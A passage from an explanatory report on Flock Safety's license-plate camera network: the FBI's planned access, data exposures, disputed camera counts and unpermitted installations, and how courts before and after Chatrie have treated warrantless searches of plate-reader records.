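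In May, more than 40 civil-society groups cited the FBI's planned purchase when they urged a House committee to ban plate readers for everything except tolls, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy organization that signed their letter. The committee blocked the proposed ban. *House Democrat presses FBI on license plate readers* (Wu, 2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote to the FBI in October that its plan "raises the risk of substantial abuses of Americans' data". *FBI Seeks Nationwide License-plate Surveillance as Bipartisan Backlash Grows* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the FBI was still seeking access at the end of that month. As of early December, the FBI does not appear to have announced a contract winner.

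### Shops, public records and data sales

Private customers mostly add to the data police can search. 404 Media reported that Home Depot and Lowe's alone supply data from hundreds of cameras. Dave Maass of EFF told the outlet that shoppers probably don't know this, and worried about "aggressive ICE agents targeting yard workers". A hardware store's parking lot is a plausible place to look for day laborers. A town council's vote to switch off its own cameras doesn't affect a store's, and public-records laws generally don't cover a retailer's files.

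Those laws do apply to police departments, and journalists used them to get the audit logs. Whether residents can also demand the photographs depends on the state. In November 2025, a judge in Skagit County, Washington, ruled that Flock images taken for two cities were public records. Florida and Georgia exempt plate data from disclosure. These exemptions protect drivers, because without them a stalker could ask a town clerk for sightings of an ex-partner's car. Extending them to the logs of police searches would be a mistake, since outsiders found several of the known cases of misuse by reading those logs. A clerk could remove the plate numbers before releasing the logs, but that would prevent people from looking up their own plates, as one citizen did in Milwaukee.

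Hawley suspected that Flock might sell drivers' data. Flock's standard contract says the company will not sell customers' data, and nobody appears to have documented a sale to a data broker or insurer. The contract lets Flock disclose footage to police or others if the company believes in good faith that this is necessary to comply with legal process or deal with an emergency.

An FBI contract would raise the question of whether Flock was keeping its promise not to sell data. Flock would not transfer ownership of any records, but it would charge the bureau to look at data that other customers own. Departments that had opted in could hardly call this a breach, though drivers might see little difference between selling access to the data and selling the data itself.

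### Stolen logins and exposed cameras

In November 2025 Wyden and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat in the House, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Flock's security. According to The Washington Times (2026), they cited reports that thieves had stolen the logins of at least 35 customer accounts and traded them on Russian cybercrime forums. The commission has not announced an investigation, but it usually keeps investigations confidential.

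Although thirty-five accounts are a tiny share of Flock's customers, a thief with one police login could search every camera that the department can search, which for most departments means cameras across much of the country. Multi-factor authentication blocks most thieves who have only a password. Flock said at the time that 97 percent of its police customers had turned it on. If that share applied to its 4,800 connected agencies, about 140 had not.

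In November 2025, Benn Jordan, who testified at Hawley's hearing, and other researchers published a series of security weaknesses in Flock's cameras. Flock replied that an attacker would need physical access to a camera. That makes a mass attack difficult, but the cameras hang on roadside poles, where people have been vandalizing them. In December, Jordan and 404 Media showed that live video from at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which film people as well as cars, was open to anyone on the internet. Flock called this a limited misconfiguration and said it had fixed it.

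DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, reports in *One Stolen Flock Camera, 1.6 Million Plate Photos* (2026) that one camera exposed 1.6 million images in 21 days, or about 76,000 a day. At six to 12 pictures per vehicle, that implies 6,000 to 13,000 vehicles a day, which is believable for a busy road. If the pictures were still on the camera, Flock's policy of keeping them there only briefly had failed.

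Joshua Michael, another security researcher, found in November 2025 that Flock had left records of its devices' locations exposed. The records did not show where drivers had been. Michael says he emailed Flock on November 13 and followed up twice. The company replied once, to say it was looking into the report, and he heard nothing more. He downloaded the records in December.

### How many cameras?

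On September 23, 2026, the day of the Senate hearing, Michael published a map of those records. It shows more than 170,000 Flock cameras and more than 130,000 other devices (Mazurov, 2026, *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline*). Flock had told reporters it had more than 120,000 cameras. Hawley cited Michael's work at the hearing, and several outlets reported that Flock had understated its network.

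The explanation is probably that the map includes cameras Flock had not yet installed. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) went through the underlying file, in which each device has a status. Here is its count for the Falcon family, Flock's main plate readers:

| Status in December 2025 | Falcon-family cameras | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| In service | 123,638 | 214,073 |
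| Planned | 41,281 | 83,427 |
| Decommissioned | 18,939 | 38,190 |
| Unknown | 0 | 11 |

Adding the planned devices to those in service gives

214,073 + 83,427 = 297,500,

almost exactly the 300,000 devices reported for the map. The same sum for cameras gives about 165,000, which is close to 170,000 but not equal to it, so Michael may have counted a few other models as cameras. The site's analysis also goes against its own interest, since it campaigns against Flock and a larger number would have helped it.

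Mazurov visited six of the mapped locations in Arizona and found a Flock camera at each. That supports the coordinates but says little about the total. If only three-quarters of the mapped cameras existed, six random visits would still all succeed with a probability of

0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18,

or nearly one time in five.

By late September, volunteers had separately logged 115,062 active Flock cameras, each of which someone had seen on the street, so the true number is unlikely to be far below Flock's figure.

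Still, the file doesn't match Flock's earlier figure. The company advertised 80,000 cameras in October 2025, but its own records listed over 120,000 in service two months later. It is very unlikely to have installed 40,000 in between. The advertised figure was probably out of date. If so, much of the network's apparent growth since October happened before then. Flock may also not count its Condor video cameras. The file lists 13,231 of them in service, which would have brought the total to about 137,000.

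The file also lists 15,807 acoustic sensors in service, which listen for sounds such as gunshots, and 725 units that let an operator speak to people on the street. A council that approved "cameras" may not know that its vendor also sells these devices. One camera, at the FBI's headquarters, is named "FBI Pilot Camera", which suggests a trial but doesn't show whether the FBI could search anyone else's cameras.

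Flock does not appear to have publicly disputed the map's figures. *Flock’s Enforcer Moves To Scrub Map Exposing Its 300,000-Device Network* (Kresak, 2026) reports that a brand-protection firm called Doppel filed a trademark complaint to have the map taken down. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Michael said Flock also sent him a letter threatening to sue. He had heard from a reporter that the company had emailed customers, calling him a malicious actor and saying it had notified law enforcement. Flock did not answer Smalley's request for comment.

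*Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the site was offline by September 28, though the Internet Archive had kept a copy. "I'm not backing down," Michael said a few days later.

Flock can arguably object to the download, because researchers who find a flaw usually take only enough data to prove it, while Michael took the whole file and published it. But trademark law exists mainly to stop buyers from confusing one company's products with another's, and few people would mistake a map titled "Flock Surveillance Map" for a Flock product. Flock had sent a similar demand in early 2025 to the creator of DeFlock, a volunteer map of plate readers. The creator refused with EFF's help and kept the map online.

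### Cameras without a permit

Officials in St. Lucie County, Florida, thought the county had 52 Flock cameras, but in September 2026 they found 14 more that had no permit (Washenko, 2026, *Florida county finds 11 unpermitted Flock cameras with unidentified owners*). They were under pressure to find every camera because the state had ordered police to remove Flock cameras from state-managed roads by September 30 and county commissioners had banned them from county roads.

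At first nobody knew who owned the 14 unauthorized cameras in St. Lucie County, Florida. The commissioners planned to watch them to see whether anyone came forward (WFTV, *Unauthorized license plate reader cameras found in Florida*, 2026). By late September, 11 remained unclaimed (TechSpot, *A Florida county discovered 14 Flock cameras nobody authorized*, 2026). County staff were still working to remove cameras on October 5 (Breckenridge, *St. Lucie County discovers 14 unpermitted Flock Cameras as removal deadline nears*, 2026).

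A missing permit doesn't prove Flock put up a camera on its own initiative. A homeowners' association, a business or another police agency may have ordered it and assumed somebody else had handled the paperwork. But Flock's cameras send their pictures to Flock's servers, and the company bills its customers, so it should be able to identify each camera's owner quickly.

Flock's own role is clearer in some other cities. Cambridge, Massachusetts, switched off its 16 cameras in October 2025 while it reconsidered the program. Flock's technicians then installed two more without the city's knowledge, and Cambridge ended the contract in December. In Evanston, Illinois, Flock took down most of its cameras after the city canceled its contract, then put them back up without permission. The city sent a cease-and-desist letter and covered the cameras with plastic until Flock removed them.

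## Do police need a warrant to search the network?

Most courts that have considered the question have let police search license-plate records without a warrant. The Supreme Court has never decided a case about plate readers, but it ruled on phone location records in June 2026. Federal trial judges have since disagreed about what that decision means for cars.

The Fourth Amendment bans "unreasonable searches and seizures" and allows warrants only "upon probable cause". A warrant must also describe the place police will search and the people or things they will seize (text quoted in Bomboy, 2026, *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*). An officer who types a plate number into Flock's website is searching a database in the ordinary sense, but a court may decide that this is not a "search" under the amendment, where the word has a narrower meaning.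 Police normally need a warrant for a constitutional search, with exceptions such as emergencies. If the lookup isn't a constitutional search, the amendment doesn't require the officer to have a warrant, or any reason at all.

### From a phone booth to Google's servers

Until the 1960s, courts mostly asked whether police had physically intruded on someone's property. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), FBI agents had attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded Charles Katz phoning in illegal bets. They never entered the booth, but the Supreme Court held that they had carried out a search. Justice John Harlan proposed a two-part test that courts still use: the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

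The Court applied the test to driving in *United States v. Knotts* (1983). Police had hidden a radio beeper in a drum of chloroform and used its signal to help follow a car carrying the drum to a cabin in Wisconsin. The justices held that this was not a search, because a driver on public roads shows anyone who looks where the car is going. They left open how they would rule on "dragnet-type law enforcement practices", and lawyers now argue about whether that phrase describes Flock.

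In *United States v. Jones* (2012), all nine justices agreed that police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS tracker to a suspected drug dealer's car and followed it for four weeks. The majority opinion relied on the physical intrusion of attaching the tracker, so it doesn't help drivers who object to Flock, whose cameras never touch a car. But five justices, in two separate opinions, thought long-term tracking could invade privacy even without a physical intrusion. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that such tracking could reveal visits to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic, a union meeting or a mosque.

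A majority adopted that view in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating robberies had obtained phone-company records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The records gave 12,898 locations over 127 days, or about 101 a day, according to *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, a 2026 decision by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that obtaining the records was a search because people reasonably expect privacy in "the whole of their physical movements". It also called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. Opponents of plate readers quote the phrase about physical movements, while Flock quotes the passage about cameras.

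After *Carpenter*, police could still argue that a small amount of location data was different. The Court rejected that argument for phones on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. After someone robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a geofence warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. Google eventually gave them Okello Chatrie's name and about two hours of his location history, as NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains.

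Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that police had conducted a search. The government pointed out that two hours is far less than the months of data in *Carpenter*. Kagan replied that even two hours can reveal deeply private activities, and that "[w]here the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies". The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid or settle the status of roadside cameras.

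Six justices ruled for Chatrie on this point, but only five accepted Kagan's reasoning. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, would have held that the location history was one of Chatrie's own "papers and effects", which Google was keeping for him. That theory would probably do little to help a driver, because Flock's photographs belong to the police departments and other customers whose cameras took them. A challenge to plate readers may therefore need the votes of all five other justices in the majority.

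### How lawful photographs could add up to a search

Nobody in the Norfolk case argued that taking one photograph of a car on a public street is a search. Opponents of the cameras rely on the aggregation argument, which holds that many observations, each lawful alone, can together amount to a search that needs a warrant. Applied to Flock, it goes roughly like this:

1. People reasonably expect that police will not compile a record of the whole of their movements, even their movements in public.
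2. Flock's cameras photograph cars often enough, and in enough places, to produce such a record or something close to it.
3. An officer who runs a historical search obtains that record.
4. A historical search is therefore a search under the Fourth Amendment, and police normally need a warrant for it.

Flock first replies that drivers cannot reasonably expect their license plates to be private, because states require plates so that other people can read them. According to Flock Safety's *Automated License Plate Readers and the Fourth Amendment* (2025), the Washington Court of Appeals in *State v. Simonson* treated a Flock photograph as equivalent to an officer writing down a plate number, and considered the number of photographs irrelevant.

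That argument works well against a challenge to a single photograph. But if the number of photographs never mattered, police could photograph every car at every corner and keep the pictures forever, and five justices in *Jones* had already objected to a record of that kind. Norfolk did not dispute that its residents could reasonably expect police not to track the whole of their movements. The first premise is therefore fairly secure. Courts disagree much more about whether Flock's records come close to showing the whole of a person's movements.

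The third premise depends on a difference between watching people and looking back at where they have been. An officer who wants to tail a car must choose it beforehand and spend hours following it. With stored records, police can choose the car later. At his hearing, for example, Hawley worried about a list of people attending a gun show. Through ordinary observation, police could compile that list only if officers had stood at the entrance writing down plates.

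The Court in *Carpenter* gave weight to this "retrospective quality" of phone records. That quality can't be enough on its own, because a shop's security video is also retrospective, and the ruling did not restrict security cameras. Searching past records becomes more intrusive as the cameras cover more of a person's life, so this premise depends on the second one.

### Norfolk's 176 cameras

The most detailed evidence on the second premise comes from Norfolk, Virginia, where two residents, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued the city. Norfolk's police had 176 Flock cameras in 75 clusters, spread over 66 square miles. Over four and a half months in early 2025, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. They read the full plate of each car two or three times on an average day. When a car appeared more than once in a day, the sightings were on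 average 2.5 to 3.5 miles and 45 to 50 minutes apart.

Judge Mark Davis ruled for the city on January 27, 2026. He noted that police in *Carpenter* had obtained 30 to 50 times as many locations a day, and from a cellphone, which people carry into homes and doctors' offices. Norfolk's system had many thousands more blind spots than cameras, he wrote, and it couldn't show where a trip began or ended, or where a driver had stopped in between.

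Davis also had to follow a 2021 decision by the federal appeals court above him, the Fourth Circuit. Baltimore's police had hired a company to photograph about 90 percent of the city from planes for about 12 hours a day and keep the pictures for 45 days. People and cars showed up only as blurred dots. The court still held that looking at the stored pictures was a search, because police could follow a dot around the city and use other information to work out who it was. Davis compared Norfolk's system to those pictures covered by a black sheet of paper with 75 holes in it.

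The comparison fits Norfolk's own cameras. But since July 2025 Virginia law has prevented Norfolk from sharing its Flock data outside the state, and the city generally keeps records for only 21 days. Flock's whole network records many drivers more often than one city's cameras do. By the company's figures, the average registered vehicle in the United States passes a camera a little more than twice a day. That is about as often as Norfolk's police cameras read the plates of Schmidt and Arrington, whose cars were among the 5 percent those cameras recorded most. The two measures aren't exactly comparable, since Flock's total includes private cameras and may count some cars twice, but they suggest that one city's system is a poor guide to what a national search can return.

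Davis said that cameras like Norfolk's did not go too far "today", but he expected that a denser network might someday. He added in a footnote that with a camera on one street corner after another, the case might look like *Jones*.

The residents were also at a disadvantage on standing, the requirement that a person suing in federal court have a real injury that the court can remedy. Davis found that Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the daily photographing of their cars and the storage of those images, but not searches of the database, because police had never looked them up. In *Carpenter* and the Baltimore case, however, the search took place when police obtained or looked at the data. Standing did not decide the case, because Davis still considered what a search of Norfolk's records could reveal. But criminal defendants whose records police have searched are probably the best people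 to bring this argument.

Schmidt and Arrington have appealed. Their lawyers, Soyfer and Frommer of the Institute for Justice, filed the *Opening Brief of Appellants* (2026) in April, more than two months before *Chatrie*. The ACLU and EFF filed a supporting brief emphasizing that the camera systems combine separate sightings into large, interconnected databases, according to the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*. In its *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, the Policing Project also asks the court to treat Norfolk's use of its cameras as a search. The Fourth Circuit appears not to have ruled as of early December.

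### Three judges after *Chatrie*

The first federal ruling on Flock after *Chatrie* favored the police. Detectives investigating two kidnappings in California had queried the Flock cameras of two cities and obtained four photographs from each. In *United States v. Riley*, the federal district court in Los Angeles held that this was not a Fourth Amendment search, because eight photographs could not reveal the defendant's complete routes or private associations. Orin Kerr, a Stanford law professor who reported the decision in Reason on September 16, expected an appeal and saw good reason to believe courts would rethink plate readers because of *Chatrie*.

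*Riley* was an easy case for the police because someone who accepts the whole aggregation argument could still say that eight photographs are too few to require a warrant. In 2024, another judge in Davis's district had likewise found that three Flock photographs of a robbery suspect's car were too few, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough*.

The Oklahoma case involved far more data and a much weaker reason for looking. In May 2026 Freddie Alaniz, a Tulsa County deputy sheriff, noticed that Melisa Kyle's car had a California plate and looked up the plate in Flock's national database. He received a month of records showing more than 50 sightings of the car in several states. Alaniz then stopped Kyle, questioned her about her travels, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine.

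Alaniz had typed "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that he had seen Kyle change lanes without signaling. Jacob Sullum wrote in Reason that Alaniz had not witnessed any violation when he typed those words. On either account, he had no evidence of a serious crime, and a missed turn signal would hardly explain why he needed a month of the car's location history.

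On October 1, Judge Sara Hill held that Alaniz had conducted an unconstitutional search, which she called "indiscriminate mass surveillance". Hill accepted that Flock's cameras record people's movements in less detail than phones do, but she objected that the cameras collect everyone's whereabouts and that police can then use the records "for any purpose whenever convenient". In response to the point about public roads, she said that phones also move through public places in plain view, yet the Supreme Court protected their records. *Judge rules Flock cameras violate the Fourth Amendment* (Rowe, 2026) reports that Hill thought courts might need to reconsider how older precedents apply as surveillance technology advances.

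Because Alaniz had searched the car mainly on the basis of the Flock records, Hill ordered suppression, which means prosecutors can't use the drugs as evidence. She was concerned with tracking over "an extended period of time" and did not require a warrant for every plate search. She does not appear to have set a number of days or sightings that would require one.

A Flock spokesperson said the ruling "goes against the overwhelming weight of authority" and that the company expected an appeal to overturn it. On appeal, the government could also argue that Alaniz acted in good faith, since he ran his search a month before *Chatrie*. Courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search on that ground, but usually when police relied on a warrant, a statute or a binding court decision. Alaniz had no warrant, and Flock's published list of favorable rulings includes none from the appeals court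 that covers Oklahoma.

In November, Judge Bill Lewis of Alabama declined to follow Hill. Prosecutors had accused the defendant of taking a minor across state lines for sex. The defendant cited Hill's decision and asked Lewis to exclude evidence from a plate search. Lewis wrote that the cameras provide only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time", according to Sanders (2026), in *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*. He found Hill's reasoning unpersuasive and said courts must not speculate about what Flock may be able to do in the future.

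That criticism applies to the part of Hill's opinion where she warned that plate readers could come to resemble drones hovering over a whole city, but not to the 50 sightings Alaniz had already received. Lewis's stronger point is that a car leaves no record between cameras. Davis had said the same about Norfolk, and *Chatrie* doesn't directly answer it, because Google recorded phones' locations every two minutes or so, wherever they went.

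### More than 40 courts

The claim that more than 40 courts have found no warrant necessary is roughly right. Flock Safety's published list of favorable decisions, last updated in August 2026, has 44 entries from about 40 courts. Of those entries, 32 are federal and 12 are from the states. Sullum also found that challenges had been "almost uniformly unsuccessful".

The count needs some discounting. The Ninth Circuit entry is only one judge's concurring opinion, which the court did not adopt. At least two entries are older than *Carpenter*. More importantly, 43 of the 44 came before *Chatrie*, and the other, from South Carolina's court of appeals, came two days after it. The entries are good evidence of what judges thought before June 2026, but weaker evidence of how judges will rule now.

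Several judges on the list, including Davis, also ruled for the police with misgivings. In *Sturdivant*, a 2025 robbery case that Flock counts as a win, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue a "close and difficult constitutional question". In *Commonwealth v. McCarthy* (2020), Massachusetts's highest court ruled that police had not conducted a search when they used records from four cameras on two bridges to Cape Cod. But it warned that with enough cameras in enough places, using the records would be a search. It decided the case before Flock had built most of its network.

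Few rulings have gone the other way. In August, Flock said the only one was *Commonwealth v. Bell*, in which a Virginia state judge in Norfolk held in 2024 that police had needed a warrant for Flock data. Virginia's court of appeals rejected that view in 2025, when it reversed another ruling by the same judge. Hill is the first federal judge to find a Flock search unconstitutional, according to the R Street Institute's *Every Car, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), though the Norfolk judge had done so earlier in state court.

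Tokson (2026), a law professor, is more optimistic about the challenges. In *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, he argues that recent federal and state cases indicate that the cameras are unconstitutional. He may be right about where the law is heading, since *Chatrie* weakened the police's main argument, that they had obtained too little data to matter. But his title goes too far as a description of what most courts have decided. Appeals courts in Virginia, Washington and South Carolina have sided with police since October 2025, and Lewis did so about two weeks after Tokson's article appeared. In *Courts Are Undecided As To Whether Police Need Warrants*, Frank (2026) contrasts Hill's decision with an Ohio ruling for the police and more accurately calls the question unsettled.

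### Which rulings other judges must follow

The decisions by Hill, Davis, Lewis and the judge in *Riley* do not bind other judges because they come from federal district courts. Other judges may find their reasoning persuasive or ignore it. Hill was free to disregard a 2025 decision for the police from her own district, which is on Flock's list. If an Oklahoma deputy ran the same search again, another judge in that district could rule differently.

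Federal appeals courts have more authority because their published decisions bind the district courts in their circuits. A published Fourth Circuit ruling in the Norfolk case would bind federal district courts in Virginia, Maryland, West Virginia and the Carolinas. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Georgia and Florida, heard arguments in another Flock case, *United States v. Slaybaugh*, on July 29 and does not appear to have ruled by early December. If it requires a warrant, Lewis will have to follow that rule in later cases.

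Besides the concurrence, Flock lists two appeals-court decisions in its favor. One, from the Eleventh Circuit in 2011, is unpublished, so it isn't binding. The other is *United States v. Porter*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in March 2026. If the Fifth Circuit issued it as precedent, it binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, although defendants there can argue that *Chatrie* has undermined it.

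State appeals courts can bind the trial courts below them, and a state's highest court has final authority over the meaning of the state's constitution, which may protect privacy more strongly than the Fourth Amendment does. Some opponents are therefore suing under state law. A California judge dismissed one such suit, over San Jose's cameras, the day after Hill's ruling. *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* (Harper, 2026) describes another, filed against Wichita under the Kansas Constitution. Only the US Supreme Court can settle the federal question nationwide, and it usually waits until appeals courts disagree.

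### What separates the two lines of cases

Here is how much location data each of the main cases involved:

| Case | Location data | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | 12,898 phone locations over 127 days | Yes |
| Baltimore's planes | Outdoor movements in most of the city by day, kept for 45 days | Yes |
| *Chatrie* | About two hours of one phone's locations | Yes |
| Oklahoma (Hill) | More than 50 sightings in several states over a month | Yes |
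| Norfolk (Davis) | Two or three sightings a day per plaintiff, kept for 21 days | No |
| California (*Riley*) | Eight photographs from two cities | No |

The number of sightings explains *Riley* but not the disagreement between Hill and Davis. The Oklahoma data contained fifty sightings in a month, or fewer than two a day. At two or three a day, Norfolk's police would have had 42 to 63 sightings of each plaintiff's car at any time, so the Oklahoma data were no denser than the records Davis thought insufficient.

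The cases differ more in other ways. Alaniz looked up Kyle in a national database and learned about trips across several states, whereas Davis considered one city's cameras, and Norfolk police had not looked up the plaintiffs. Hill could also rely on *Chatrie*, which Davis did not have.

Alaniz's flimsy reason for the query probably influenced her too. In strict doctrine it shouldn't matter at this stage, because the purpose of a query affects only whether a search was justified, not whether it was a search. But the danger of letting police obtain a month of records is easier to see when a deputy did so because of an out-of-state plate than when detectives are looking for a kidnapper.

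A rule that depends on the amount of data would also be hard to apply, because an officer doesn't know how many sightings a query will return before running it. If four sightings are lawful without a warrant and 50 are not, the officer may find out only after the search that it required one. Because camera coverage differs, the requirement would also vary from town to town, and it would change whenever a neighboring department bought cameras or began sharing its records.

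A court could avoid this by considering what the system can reveal, as Davis did, but police would then need to keep track of the changing network. It could set a time limit, letting officers search back a day but not a month without a warrant. Or it could require a warrant for every historical search. Kagan's remark that the amendment applies where it applies points toward the last option, which is the easiest for officers to follow. That option also goes furthest beyond existing law, since even a detective checking whether one car passed one camera last night would need a warrant. *Knotts* and many rulings on security cameras suggest that police may do that without one.

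Even a broad ruling on historical searches would probably not affect hot-list alerts. The hardest cases would be searches by place and description, like the one in Aurora. A judge can issue a warrant for one suspect's plate on ordinary evidence, but a warrant for records of every white SUV near a gas station resembles a geofence warrant, and the Supreme Court has not said whether geofence warrants can be valid. In August a federal judge in Mississippi, citing *Chatrie*, ruled that warrants for the records of all phones near a cell tower are unconstitutional, as Smalley reported. If other courts extend that reasoning to cars, police might be unable to run some of these searches even with a warrant.

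## What other constitutional questions did the senators raise?

At the September hearing, Hawley also complained that the network logs nearly every American "as if we are criminals, yet without any due process, without any reasonable suspicion", Figueroa reported. According to Roll Call, he saw risks to the presumption of innocence too. Reasonable suspicion, due process and the presumption of innocence are separate legal rules, and probably none of them forbids a camera that photographs everyone.

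Police need reasonable suspicion to stop a driver and probable cause to arrest one, but they need neither to watch traffic from a street corner. This part of the complaint therefore succeeds only if looking at Flock's records counts as a Fourth Amendment search. In his August op-ed, Hawley recalled James Otis, a Boston lawyer who in 1761 fought writs of assistance, which let customs officers search almost anywhere for smuggled goods. An officer with a Flock login has similarly open-ended power to look people up. But the customs officers were entering homes and warehouses, while Flock's cameras record public roads, so the comparison also depends on whether looking at the records is a search.

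The Supreme Court treats the presumption of innocence mainly as a rule for trials. In *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), people awaiting trial in a New York federal jail objected to sharing rooms designed for one person and to body searches after visits. The lower courts reasoned that because these people were presumed innocent, the jail could impose only restrictions that were truly necessary. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the presumption "allocates the burden of proof in criminal trials" and may remind jurors not to infer guilt from an arrest, but doesn't determine how a jail may treat people before trial. Since the presumption didn't protect unconvicted people from body searches, it is unlikely to protect drivers from being photographed.

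Justice John Paul Stevens took a broader view in his dissent in *Bell v. Wolfish*, arguing that everyone who has not been convicted is entitled to a presumption that they have committed no crime and don't intend to commit one. Hawley's position is close to that, but even Stevens's view could hardly forbid investigation, because police have to look into innocent people to find out who is guilty.

Due process bars the government from taking someone's life, liberty or property without fair procedures, and from punishing them before a finding of guilt. In *Bell*, the Court said that a restriction reasonably related to a legitimate purpose is not by itself punishment. Storing a photograph does not deprive the driver of life, liberty or property, or punish anyone. Lindsey Isaacs did lose her liberty for 13 days, but after a judge had signed a warrant. Her strongest complaint is about what the troopers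 left out of her arrest report.

The due-process argument fits hot lists better. Kyle Dausman, the Colorado driver whom police kept stopping because of a clerk's typing error, had no obvious way to correct the record. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon held that the government had violated due process by giving people on its No Fly List no adequate way to challenge their inclusion. A traffic stop is a smaller burden than a ban on flying, but a driver whom police stop repeatedly could make a similar argument.

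### Abortion clinics and gun shows

Booker asked about women seeking abortions and Hawley about people at gun shows, and law enforcement has scanned plates in similar cases before. In May 2025 a sheriff's officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras for a woman, noting that she had had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. EFF later obtained records showing that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and asked prosecutors about charging her. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2016 that immigration agents had worked with local police in 2010 to scan plates at gun shows in Southern California. The agents compared them with the plates of cars crossing the Mexican border, hoping to catch gun smugglers.

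Officials have misused other databases in the same way. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government collects foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and the FBI can search the results for Americans. The Washington Times (2026) reports that those searches covered protesters and, in one case, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

The law on such lists begins with *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Alabama had demanded the names of the civil-rights organization's members in the state, and a judge fined the NAACP $100,000 for refusing. The NAACP showed that members whose names had come out earlier had lost jobs and faced threats. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects freedom of association, and that people might stop associating if the state can find out who they are. Security Boulevard's *Flock You! Pushback on License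 Plate Readers* (2026) applies this to police who can see which cars regularly visit a church or mosque, and suggests that the First Amendment may matter more here than the Fourth.

The argument is stronger for some destinations than others. Attending a political rally or a mosque is clearly protected, and attending a gun show probably is in part, since people go there to organize as well as to shop. A patient visiting a clinic isn't obviously associating with anyone in the constitutional sense. In *Dallas v. Stanglin* (1989), a case about teenage dance halls, the Court held that there is no general right of "social association". A woman who crosses a state line for an abortion might have a stronger claim under the right to travel. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2022, when the Court ended the federal right to abortion, that a state may not bar its residents from making such a trip. But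 he wrote only for himself, and tracking a trip is different from forbidding it.

Police can reply that they have not forced anyone to disclose anything, because people drove to these places in plain view. That argument was also central to *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the main obstacle to lawsuits of this kind. After riots in the 1960s, the Army collected information about political activity, mostly from news reports and public meetings, and stored it in a computer at Fort Holabird in Maryland. Activists sued, saying that the system deterred them from speaking. The U.S. Supreme Court threw out the case by five votes to four. It held that allegations of a "subjective 'chill'" are no substitute for "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". In earlier cases the government had regulated people or compelled them to do something, but the Army had only gathered information.

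A driver who avoids a gun show because of a camera at the gate seems to be in much the same position as the plaintiffs in *Laird*. But in April 2026 the Court made one kind of chilling-effect claim easier to bring. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed the donor list of First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women but doesn't provide abortions. The justices held unanimously that First Choice could sue even though no court had yet enforced the subpoena, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision*. Donors had sworn that they would be less willing to give if the state learned their names, and a promise to keep the list confidential didn't remove the harm, because disclosure to the government was itself an injury.

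That reasoning helps drivers, since Flock's defenders also point to limits on who sees the data. But the distinction in *Laird* still applies, because New Jersey had made a demand, while license-plate cameras record drivers without demanding anything from them.

Plaintiffs do better when they can show that police singled them out. In 1989 a federal appeals court let churches sue over immigration agents' secret recordings of their services, because attendance had fallen. In *Hassan v. City of New York* (2015), another appeals court let Muslims sue over claims that police had photographed worshippers at mosques and collected their plate numbers. They claimed discrimination, which is a more definite injury than a general fear of surveillance. Flock's audit logs could also provide evidence that police singled someone out. A demonstrator who finds their own plate in a log, with "protest" listed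 as the reason for the search, can point to a particular search by a particular officer, which the plaintiffs in *Laird* could not.

### A right the Constitution does not name

Durbin noted at the hearing that the Constitution doesn't explicitly mention privacy, but that courts have inferred that it should be protected. The best-known cases concern personal decisions. In *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on contraceptives as applied to married couples. It later extended similar protection to sexual relationships and to abortion, though it ended the protection for abortion in 2022. These rulings limit what the government may forbid, but they don't directly address what information it may record.

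*Whalen v. Roe* (1977) is closer to Flock. New York kept a computer file of everyone who received certain addictive prescription drugs. The file covered about 100,000 prescriptions a month, and nearly all of the patients had done nothing wrong. The Court acknowledged an interest in keeping personal matters private and warned about "vast amounts of personal information" in government computers, but it unanimously upheld the system. The state locked up the tapes, let only a few dozen employees see them and destroyed the records after five years.

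Opponents of Flock could argue that thousands of agencies can search its network, so the safeguards that reassured the Court are missing. But the Court has never said clearly whether the Constitution protects personal information in this way. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), it only assumed that such a right exists and upheld the background checks in dispute. Lower courts disagree about the right's scope, and those that accept it have applied it mostly to intimate facts such as medical records.

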